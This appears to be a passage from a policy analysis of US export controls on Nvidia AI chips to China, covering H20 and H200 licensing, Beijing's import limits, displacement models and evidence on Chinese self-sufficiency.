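The history of Huawei's phone software is a closer comparison. According to ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), Huawei began developing its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in 2012 but launched it only in 2019, when American controls limited its access to US technology. More than a billion devices now use it. ITIF blames the controls for creating this competitor, and Huawei might have kept HarmonyOS in reserve if it could have relied on Google's Android. But it had started work seven years earlier,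 so it evidently wanted an alternative to Android before the controls made one necessary. According to Rhodium Group, HarmonyOS ran Android apps at first, which gave developers time to write native versions before Huawei dropped Android support in 2024. Huawei is reportedly trying something similar with software that lets CUDA-based models run on its Ascend chips.

Developers' habits also matter less if their government can overrule them. In 2024 Beijing adopted energy-efficiency rules that technically bar new H20 installations, though it hasn't necessarily enforced them. ITIF itself expects the Communist Party to prevent any foreign company from dominating the Chinese market in the long term. Software lock-in probably delays a switch, especially in training, but it can't prevent one if the government is willing to pay for it.

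### A ceiling that rises with Huawei

Until 2022, Washington set export limits on a sliding scale that rose as American technology advanced. Rhodium Group describes a version that rises with what Chinese firms can make. That version follows the older principle of "foreign availability," which discourages controlling a product if buyers can already get an equivalent elsewhere.

Suppose Huawei's best chip scores 40 on some measure of performance this year, 60 next year and 90 the year after. If Washington keeps the limit on chips sold to China at 40, Nvidia will have nothing competitive to sell there by the second year, and Huawei will take the market. A sliding scale would raise the limit to about 60 and then 90, so Nvidia could still compete.

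If the performance ceiling for exported chips is only slightly above Huawei's best chip, China would depend on Nvidia mainly for chips that Chinese companies can nearly match. For example, if the ceiling is 66 and Huawei's best chip scores 60, a cutoff would leave China with chips that perform about 9% worse, and with fewer of them if Huawei couldn't make up the quantity. A higher ceiling would make China more dependent, but it would also give China more of the computing power that the controls are supposed to limit.

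Quantity further complicates the policy, because Huawei may be able to match an American chip's performance but not make enough chips. A rule based only on Huawei's best product would let in large numbers of American chips while Chinese supply was still far short of demand.

Rhodium Group also argues that if better Chinese chips persuade Washington to permit the sale of better American ones, Beijing gains access to both by supporting Huawei. Chinese companies would have their own reason to keep a second supplier, since they couldn't be sure that the next US administration would keep permitting the sales. Rhodium Group thinks that keeping China dependent was arguably viable before October 2022, but that the controls since then have made self-reliance a matter of national security for Beijing.

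### When does an import cost Huawei a sale?

The claim that Nvidia's sales would starve Huawei of customers depends on how many chips China wants and how many it can make. If imported and domestic chips are equally good and buyers take the imports first, then:

**Displaced domestic sales = imports + domestic output − demand** (or zero, if the result is negative)

| | Shortage | Near balance |
|---|---|---|
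| Chips China wants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Chips China can make | 400 | 400 |
| Imports | 300 | 300 |
| Domestic chips sold | 400 | 200 |
| Domestic sales displaced | 0 | 200 |
| Net addition to China's supply | 300 | 100 |

In this model, every imported chip either replaces a Chinese chip, which is the benefit advocates of selling hope for, or adds to China's total, which is the harm opponents fear. During a shortage, imports increase China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

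China is now short of chips. The analyst Benjamin Ho told Kok, Yew and Ng (2026, *Jensen Huang is back*) that SMIC, China's largest foundry, was running at 98% of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that Huawei had sold its entire supply of the chip.

Chinese orders for Nvidia products give similar evidence. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, and that Chinese orders passed 6 million in total. Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027, and one source said that its partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s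 massive $70 billion GPU order* relays a later Bloomberg estimate that roughly 1% of the orders would arrive in the next few months.

The orders may exaggerate demand, since customers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, so prices are better evidence. In 2025, Chinese companies avoided a similar Nvidia card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it too expensive for its performance. Its price in China has since doubled, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026).

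Market share can mislead here, because Chinese chipmakers' share can rise without their gaining any customers. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) describes Huawei and other Chinese companies as overtaking Nvidia in China, where Nvidia still had 55% of the market in 2025 by the research firm Hutong's estimate. In the shortage column, for example, Chinese makers sell 400 chips with or without imports, but their share is 57% with imports and 100% without them.

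The shortage may not last. Suppose Chinese demand starts at 1,000 chips a year and grows by half each year, domestic output starts at 400 and doubles each year, and imports stay at 300. For the first three years, the imports displace no domestic chips. In the fourth, demand is 3,375 and domestic producers can make 3,200, so the imports displace 125. The prospect of that displacement might discourage a company from building a factory. State support reduces this effect. ITIF notes that in 2024 Beijing created a $47.5 billion chip industry fund, on top of earlier ones.

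Imports could also hurt Chinese chipmakers during a shortage by lowering prices. According to a September headline that 龙 links to, prices of some AI chips from Huawei, Cambricon and others rose 20% to 50% within two months. More Nvidia chips would probably have held those prices down, leaving the Chinese companies with less profit to spend on research.

Huawei also benefits from its customers' engineering. As Shan and Patel explain, Huawei had no leading AI lab to prove its chips, while DeepSeek had strong models but couldn't buy enough computing power. DeepSeek now reportedly helps shape Huawei's future chips, too (Hess 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). If DeepSeek could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted, it would probably have assigned fewer engineers to Ascend. This supports Huang's argument better than the sales figures do. But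 Just Security observed DeepSeek adapting its models to Chinese chips in 2025, when it still depended on American chips for training, so a plentiful supply of Nvidia chips might have slowed the collaboration without preventing it.

### What remains after a cutoff

Leverage also depends on how many chips China already has, because a cutoff would stop new purchases but leave China with those chips. Just Security compares chips to generators, whose manufacturer has no control over the power they produce once a customer owns them.

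Suppose a seller cuts off two buyers that have no other supplier, and every chip lasts exactly four years. The first buyer has a steady fleet of 1,000 chips and replaces 250 a year. The second has doubled its purchases each year, buying 100, 200, 400 and then 800 chips.

| Years after the cutoff | Steady buyer's chips | Growing buyer's chips | Growing buyer's chips if sales had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
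| 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 750 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 250 | 800 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 24,000 |

After a year, the growing buyer has lost only 7% of its chips but has less than half as many as it would have had. So for a fast-growing industry like AI, the threat at first is almost entirely lost expansion and upgrades. The threat also weakens as the buyer makes more of its own chips. If the steady buyer's factories could supply 125 chips a year from the start, its fleet would level off at 500 instead of disappearing.

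A fixed performance ceiling therefore limits Washington's leverage, since it can't threaten to withhold upgrades that it already forbids. A sliding scale would give it more to withhold. But any large delivery also gives the buyer more time to find alternatives, and a buyer that expects a cutoff can stock up, so high sales can be a sign that the buyer is preparing to do without the seller. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, found that the three main American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 through 2024. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), CSIS's explanation was that Chinese firms were probably buying ahead of expected controls.

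Customers who rent computing power keep no chips when their access ends. Kok and colleagues estimate that overseas data centers supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule on remote access. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this overseas capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

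The rule had effects within days. Tencent said that reduced access could slow development of a future AI model, and Alibaba said that it might lower its long-term data center target. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that was to serve ByteDance. These are mostly changes of plan, so they don't yet show how much computing power Chinese companies will lose. But they suggest that Just Security is right that renting out chips gives more lasting leverage than selling them. Washington has now restricted rented access while continuing to license some H200 sales, which give it less control after delivery. Analysts also expect the rule to make Chinese companies more determined to build their own systems, so Washington may not be able to use this leverage again.

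Chipmaking equipment is also durable, but it needs continuing service. Rhodium Group noted in 2025 that SMIC still relied on Tokyo Electron and ASML to service the machines it uses to make advanced chips, which gives the Japanese and Dutch governments leverage that Nvidia's chips don't give Washington. But equipment also lets China make replacements for imported chips. In the displacement model, selling chips raises the 300 while selling machines raises the 400. SMIC's factories are nearly full, so more machines would probably lead to more Chinese chips, and China would depend more on foreign maintenance and less on Nvidia.

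### Do lost sales mean less research?

The revenue argument is about the strength of American suppliers. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that if American chip companies could sell nothing to China, they would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year, and their research spending would fall by about $14 billion from a total of $56 billion. ITIF gets the research figure by multiplying the lost sales by 17.7%, the share of revenue that the industry spent on research in 2024. By the same method, losing a quarter of their Chinese revenue would reduce sales by $19 billion and research spending by about $3 billion.

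ITIF models a hypothetical complete decoupling that covers every kind of chip, including memory and sensors. AI chips are a small part of the sales it would stop. The model also assumes that nobody else would buy the chips China would have bought, which is doubtful for AI chips during a boom. China accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's $130.5 billion in revenue in fiscal 2025, according to figures in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. In the third quarter of the next fiscal year, Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion, about $10 billion more than in the previous quarter, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out."

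When Nvidia is short of manufacturing capacity, each chip it makes for China is one it can't make for another customer. Two sources in Stan's article expect Nvidia to give much of its capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next data center platform, while Chinese orders for RTX PRO 5500 cards go mostly unfilled. The revenue argument for selling to China would be much stronger if the boom ended and Chinese orders could fill idle production lines.

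CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares research spending at the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor stock index in the two years before and after each set of controls. It uses the companies' earnings calls to decide which ones the controls affected. After the 2022 controls, spending rose 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, it rose about 30% in both groups, while patent filings rose 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others.

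These figures suggest that research didn't collapse immediately, but they don't show that controls are harmless. The companies affected by the 2022 controls sold AI chips or the means to make them and gained most from the AI boom, so they might have spent even more without the controls. CSIS acknowledges this, and says government subsidies and the companies' strong market positions may also explain the figures. Patent data for the 2022 group wasn't available yet.

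Other evidence suggests that sales to China support American companies' research. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, a New York Federal Reserve analysis found that controls cut American companies' market value by $130 billion and that bank lending, profits and employment fell at affected companies. But that analysis covers many industries, and a lower share price doesn't necessarily mean less research. ITIF also finds that, among 173 American companies, those that make a larger share of their sales in China tend to spend a larger share of revenue on research. The correlation is moderate and may mostly reflect the kinds of companies involved, because chip designers tend to spend heavily on research and sell to Chinese electronics factories.

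CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that losing market share in China could eventually make American companies less competitive, and a two-year comparison during a boom can't rule that out. But sales can also strengthen China as a competitor. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the looser policy before 2018 brought American companies revenue and also allowed China to develop some competitive capabilities.

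### Selling the stack to everyone else

Some advocates of exports care as much about sales to other countries as about sales to China. ITIF wants American technology to underpin digital infrastructure in Africa, Europe, Southeast Asia and the Americas, so that American companies rely less on Chinese customers. This was one reason it opposed the AI Diffusion Rule's caps. The Trump administration has pursued a similar aim through agreements such as one with the United Arab Emirates, which Rhodium Group expected to include security requirements that would shut out Chinese suppliers.

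Dependence should be easier to create in these markets than in China. Most of the countries have no AI chip industry to protect, and Huawei can't yet meet demand at home, so it probably has few chips to spare for export. American companies can also sell cloud services and AI models along with the hardware, and after a cutoff customers would lose access to those much sooner than they would lose the use of chips they own. The risk of losing these buyers to Huawei will grow if Chinese production catches up with Chinese demand.

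However, countries that buy American chips may not use the rest of the American stack. Owners can run whatever code they choose on their chips, so a data center in Malaysia could run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware. Governments that feel too dependent on the United States could also keep some Chinese equipment as insurance, and they would have more reason to do so if Washington used its position to extract concessions.

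When third countries such as the Emirates depend on American chips, Washington gains leverage over their governments, but only indirect leverage over Beijing. Their dependence can deprive Huawei of foreign customers and help Washington control whether Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. But it doesn't make China itself need American chips, and if Huawei were shut out of foreign markets, China would have less to lose from a break with the American supply chain.

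## What happened when the United States allowed H20 and H200 sales?

The United States let Nvidia sell two previously blocked chips to China, the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in January 2026. If loosening controls preserves dependence, Chinese companies should have bought Nvidia chips in place of some Huawei chips, whereas if it mostly adds computing power, they should have bought them in addition to every Huawei chip they could get. Either outcome required the Chinese government to let the Nvidia chips in, but it kept most of them out.

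### The H20 returned, but few companies bought it

Nvidia designed the H20 to score just below the 2023 thresholds, and it sold well while exporters needed no license. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending April 27, 2025, about 12% of its data center revenue. On April 9, the US government told the company that H20 exports now required a license. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for leftover chips and supplies it had already agreed to buy.

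A chip made for one country is hard to sell anywhere else, so the break hurt the seller as well as the buyers. Nvidia did sell some of the stock outside China, which added $180 million to its results in the next quarter, according to Fortune (2025). The loss gave Nvidia a strong reason to lobby to reopen the market, as Hirschman would have predicted, but it did little to make China depend on Nvidia.

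The Trump administration changed course in July and began licensing sales to approved buyers. In August it announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of the proceeds. The legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. When Nvidia reported its results later that month, the government had not issued a regulation to carry out the plan.

Beijing's response was hostile. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors," citing calls in Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies in China from buying it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology had reportedly offended senior Chinese leaders.

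Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the coming quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, Fortune reported. But the licenses brought in about $60 million. Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) put data center revenue at $51 billion for the quarter to October 2025.

The H20 did not change between April and August, and Chinese alternatives can't have improved much in those four months, so Beijing's campaign is the most likely reason for most of the collapse. But some buyers had probably stocked up early in 2025 because they expected a ban, and they would have needed fewer chips later in the year even without the campaign.

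### The January 2026 rule

After meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, President Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to ABC News. That December, he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200, which has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

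*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and memory speed. BIS could still refuse any application.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
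|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in the rule | Under 21,000 | Under 6,500 | |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | About 56,000 | 8,000 | No |

The memory ceiling is new, since the 2023 formulas did not include memory. AMD's MI325X falls under both ceilings, though it is less than 1% below the one for processing performance.

The exporter must also certify that the total processing performance of a chip's exports to China and Macau is no more than 50% of what the same chip has supplied to American customers, for use in the United States, since it first went on sale there. If those customers have received 1 million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could receive 500,000. Because the limit is based on American sales of one older chip, it is far less than half of America's AI computing power, and it will hardly grow as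 American buyers move to newer chips. A chip sold only in China has a quota of zero, so Nvidia couldn't use this route for another chip like the H20.

In a second certification, the exporter must state that Chinese orders will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This addresses the objection that, during a shortage, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers. But a company short of supply would find this hard to promise, and Nvidia (2026) reported "certain supply constraints" in its filing for the quarter to July 26. Nvidia could make the promise more easily for chips already in stock than for new ones, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell with closely related processes, so new H200s could take capacity from Blackwell.

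Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms the chips' processing performance, memory speed and capacity, and connection speed. The test can reveal whether an exporter is sending faster chips than it declared, but not how the buyer will use them.

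TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips shipped to China directly from another country still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States for testing and then export them again. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that this detour let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. Such a tariff is easier to defend legally than the 15% share of H20 sales, but testing the chips in American laboratories probably did not ease Chinese fears of tampering.

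The remaining conditions concern the customer:

- The chips must not be for military or intelligence use, and no company on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
- The buyer must have procedures for screening remote users. The exporter gives BIS a list of any from China and seven other places.
- A cloud company that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to an undisclosed user without permission.
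- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but much of the information comes from the customer. The rule is also stricter with Chinese companies abroad than at home. An application from ByteDance for a data center in Beijing could get case-by-case review, while an application for the same chips in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial.

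### From "trivial" to $2.4 billion

In February 2026 the US government licensed small amounts of H200s for particular Chinese customers. Nvidia still assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers in its forecast that month and again in May, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*. By May, Washington had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

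Deliveries were slower than approvals. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). H200 sales there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to July 26 (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026).

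ByteDance and Tencent had taken deliveries by August. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, a group that includes the H200, to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

| Nvidia's quarter ending | Products | Sales to China | Share of data center revenue |
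|---|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | 12% |
| July 27, 2025 | H20 | None | 0% |
| October 26, 2025 | H20 | Under $0.1 billion | About 0.1% |
| July 26, 2026 | H200 | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
| October 25, 2026 | Hopper products, including the H200 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |

At an assumed price of $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion corresponds to 80,000 chips, compared with 96,000 at $25,000 or 60,000 at $40,000. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, which is consistent with these counts.

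Revenue is a poor measure of how much computing power China received. If an H20 cost $12,000, the $4.6 billion spent in early 2025 bought about 380,000 of them, with the same combined TPP as about 57,000 H200s. On these assumptions, the H200 quarter gave China about 40% more processing performance for roughly half the money. Anyone who values the sales for the commercial tie they create should prefer selling H20s, because each dollar of H200 sales gives China much more of the computing power that the controls are meant to limit.

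In May 2025, Huang valued China's AI market, which Nvidia hoped to regain, at $50 billion. A year of H200 sales to China at the best quarter's rate would bring in less than a fifth of that.

### Beijing's quota

Chinese officials decide case by case whether H200s may enter the mainland. In July 2026, they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models, according to a report from The Information relayed by AsiaOne. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. For inference, officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first.

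*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington had licensed each buyer for up to about 100,000 chips, but Beijing approved the purchases on the condition that most of the chips stay outside the mainland. American rules offered case-by-case review only for China and Macau. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Hong Kong was almost the only place that met both governments' requirements.

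Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes that Hong Kong can't power the chips. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so one company's full allowance of 100,000 would need 70 megawatts, and ten such allowances would need 700 megawatts, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

In early November two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia's accounts show at most $3.3 billion in licensed sales to China in 2026 through October 25. Kessler had also said in July that very few had reached Hong Kong. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sold, or the estimate may have been too high.

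The Chinese government has said little about its reasons for the limits. In 2025 it spoke of security flaws in the H20. When Reuters asked about the H200s in Hong Kong, neither the industry ministry nor the state planning agency responded. Reuters attributes the limits to reluctance to depend more on American technology, and the instruction to use Chinese chips for inference fits that explanation. Beijing seems to have allowed in American chips mainly for training, where Chinese ones are weakest, and reserved the rest of the market for Chinese chipmakers.

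This policy is costly for Chinese AI companies. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers may not have paid that much, but EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university's purchase of two H200 cards for 437,350 yuan (more than $60,000) each, about twice the price assumed above for licensed sales. Beijing evidently thought that protecting its chipmakers and limiting its dependence were worth making computing power scarcer and more expensive.

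### Why Nvidia stopped

On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese import limits must be part of the explanation. Nvidia had already taken a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of its fiscal year, and told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling everything its licenses covered. Making or reserving more chips that might never leave Hong Kong would have been a poor use of scarce supply.

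But those limits don't fully explain the decision. Nvidia had kept China out of its forecasts all year and still shipped H200s when it could. It could have kept shipping them, since American licenses remained available. A rule BIS issued that week restricted remote access to chips but didn't ban licensed H200 exports.

Nvidia's position in Washington had changed. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, had resigned the week before Kress's announcement, partly over a relationship with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia created a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*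 (2026). With so little Chinese revenue at stake, Nvidia probably thought that continuing the sales wasn't worth the political risk.

Nvidia could afford to stop selling Hopper chips to China. In August it had forecast $108 billion in revenue for the next quarter without counting on China, and TNW (2026) remarked that the company could lose a market the size of China's and still grow. Revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, which would have beaten the forecast by more than $5 billion even without the Hopper sales to China.

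Huang returned as chief executive on November 23, but Nvidia has not announced that it will resume shipments. On December 1 he told two House committees that shutting out American suppliers would give Huawei a protected home market to grow in, and compared this with how the United States lost its lead in 5G networks. He found little support in the Senate two days later. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

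### Did buyers rush back?

The high H200 prices and the orders for millions of RTX PRO 5500 cards show that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's revenue from customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, also doubled in a year, to $7.9 billion in the quarter that ended July 26, 2026. That was about 8% of the company's total revenue, roughly the same share as before.

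H200s accounted for less than $0.9 billion of that $7.9 billion. Nvidia doesn't break down the rest, which may include gaming cards, networking equipment and systems for data centers abroad. Chinese companies therefore remained substantial customers, even though Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. They were mostly buying other products or buying in other places.

Advocates of selling were right that there was demand for a good chip, but wrong if they expected demand alone to decide the outcome. The sales don't show whether their larger claim is true, that more access to Nvidia's hardware keeps developers on its software. Deliveries lasted about five months, which is too short to test the claim because a company may keep using the same programming tools for years. Buyers were also adding to existing Nvidia systems, so their purchases don't show whether H200s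 would have stopped anyone from moving to Huawei.

### Did the imports replace Chinese chips?

There is no sign that these sales displaced Chinese chips. The first H200s arrived while Chinese chips were in short supply, and in the displacement model from the previous section, each chip imported during a shortage adds to China's total. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips in inference, the work they do best, kept the H200 out of that work and made displacement even less likely.

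This favors the opponents of selling, although the sales involved little computing power. Measured by TPP, 80,000 H200s equal about 8% of the overseas capacity that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have at the end of 2026. A larger flow, such as the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong, might have drawn DeepSeek's engineers away from Huawei's hardware. The sales also took place during a shortage, so they can't show what would happen once Chinese factories catch up with demand.

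### Who decided how many chips China got?

A sale needs the agreement of several parties, so the strictest one sets the volume:

**H200 sales = the smallest of US-licensed volume, Chinese-approved volume, Nvidia's available supply and Chinese demand**

The first two limits are known only roughly, but the gap between them is large:

| | H200s |
|---|---|
| US licenses, if ten companies could each buy 100,000 | Up to 1,000,000 |
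| Chinese approvals, as reported in July 2026 | Under 200,000 |
| Sales through October 2026, at $30,000 each | Under 110,000 |

From the summer of 2026 until the halt, Beijing's permission seems to have mattered more than Washington's. If Washington had loosened its controls further, more chips would probably have ended up in Hong Kong, and few more on the mainland. But Beijing's quota mattered only because Washington had allowed the sales. Washington can stop the trade, as it did in April 2025, when a single notice ended a business worth $4.6 billion a quarter. It can't make China buy more than Beijing wants, though, and the argument that sales keep China dependent holds only if China buys a lot.

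Beijing's caution also reduces the leverage the United States gets from the H200, since a threat to withhold the chips has little force when Beijing is already turning most of them away. The United States may still have some leverage over training, because Beijing was willing to let in H200s for that purpose even though it wanted to rely on them less. Nvidia's halt could eventually show how much China needed those chips, but a few weeks is too short for the loss to show up in the models Chinese companies produce.

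It is harder to know how Beijing would have treated a reliable supply. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Chinese buyers saw Washington block the H20, allow it again for a share of the proceeds, and then approve the much better H200, which Nvidia stopped shipping within months. Any government would hesitate to build an industry on such an unstable supply. Both offers also came after three years of controls, and Beijing might have responded differently to a stable one made before October 2022.

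## Have the controls made China less dependent on foreign chips and equipment?

China was trying to replace foreign chips before the United States began to withhold them. In 2014 it set up a national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan, then more than $20 billion. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, called for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's core components and materials within ten years. State support for chips from 2014 through 2030 comes to well over $150 billion, according to an industry estimate in The Cipher Brief. China's chip industry would therefore have grown after 2022 even without American restrictions, and only the growth beyond that counts as an effect of the controls.

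Before 2022, China was slow to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. The research firm IC Insights calculated that factories in China made 16.7% of the chips the country bought in 2021, by value, up from 12.7% in 2011. Many of those factories belonged to foreign companies, and Chinese-owned ones supplied only 6.6%.

### Self-sufficiency without controls

Beijing has pursued the same goal in industries where foreign companies were eager to sell. LG and Samsung of South Korea built battery factories in China, but from 2015 to 2019 Beijing in effect reserved its electric-car subsidies for cars with batteries from approved Chinese makers. Chinese companies went on to make most of the world's battery cells. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main step of solar panel production.

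Airliners have been much harder. COMAC, a state-owned company founded in 2008, did not get its C919 into commercial service until 2023. The plane's engines at that point came from an American-French venture, although China had wanted its own engine for years.

China seeks self-sufficiency with or without foreign controls, but its progress depends on how hard the product is to make. Advanced chips are probably closer in difficulty to jet engines than to solar panels. The controls may have mattered most by making Chinese companies more willing to use Chinese equipment. A foundry that can buy the world's best etching machine has little reason to risk its output on an untested Chinese one, even if Beijing wants it to.

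### Which comparisons help?

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the controls from everything else that changed. Suppose research spending rises from 100 to 180 at restricted companies and from 100 to 130 at similar unrestricted companies. The controls then account for at most 50 of the 80 points, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown at the same pace, but similar unrestricted companies are hard to find.

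An older American rule comes close to providing a comparison group. In 2006 officials proposed controls on exports to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses, but they dropped 18 categories before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

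Relative to the comparison group, the restricted companies' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers didn't fill the gap. The restricted companies' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those goods.

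This is good evidence that controls can push companies to innovate, but weaker evidence that they end dependence, because a patent isn't a working product. Officials also chose to control the goods with more military value, which the Chinese government may have been promoting harder anyway. That probably doesn't explain all of the extra innovation, since most of it came from companies the state didn't own. But probably few of the 2007 goods were as hard to copy as a modern lithography machine.

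Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compare companies on the Entity List with companies that aren't, using financial data from 2012 to 2024. They estimate that a listing reduced a company's revenue by 58%, its assets by 36% and its employment by 33%. They found no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a sign of whether a company will survive. They couldn't see whether listed companies moved business into new affiliates, so corporate groups as a whole may have lost less than the listed companies did.

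The two studies are compatible, because a company can shrink and still put more effort into replacing what it has lost. But some of the fall in its imports then comes from making less, and importing less for that reason doesn't make a country self-sufficient.

### Who found new partners?

The $130 billion loss in American companies' market value, mentioned earlier, comes from a New York Federal Reserve study that also traced what happened to their customers. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched American blacklists with a database of links between suppliers and customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2025), a revised version with the fullest results, identifies 92 blacklisted Chinese companies and 358 suppliers linked to them, with data through the third quarter of 2023. The researchers compared each affected American supplier with others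 of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, from three years before a listing to three years after.

The American suppliers pulled back from China more than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and began 60% to 68% fewer. They may have feared these customers would be listed next, or would resell goods to listed companies.

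New customers didn't make up for the loss. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers' number of American customers didn't change significantly, and their share of customers in allied Asian countries and the European Union didn't rise. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%.

The listed Chinese companies adapted faster. They added Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more after the listings, especially those in countries allied with it. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese chipmakers until the Dutch government restricted their export. So China replaced part of its dependence on the United States with dependence on US allies. This reduced Washington's own leverage, but China still depended on the wider group of countries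 that could cut it off.

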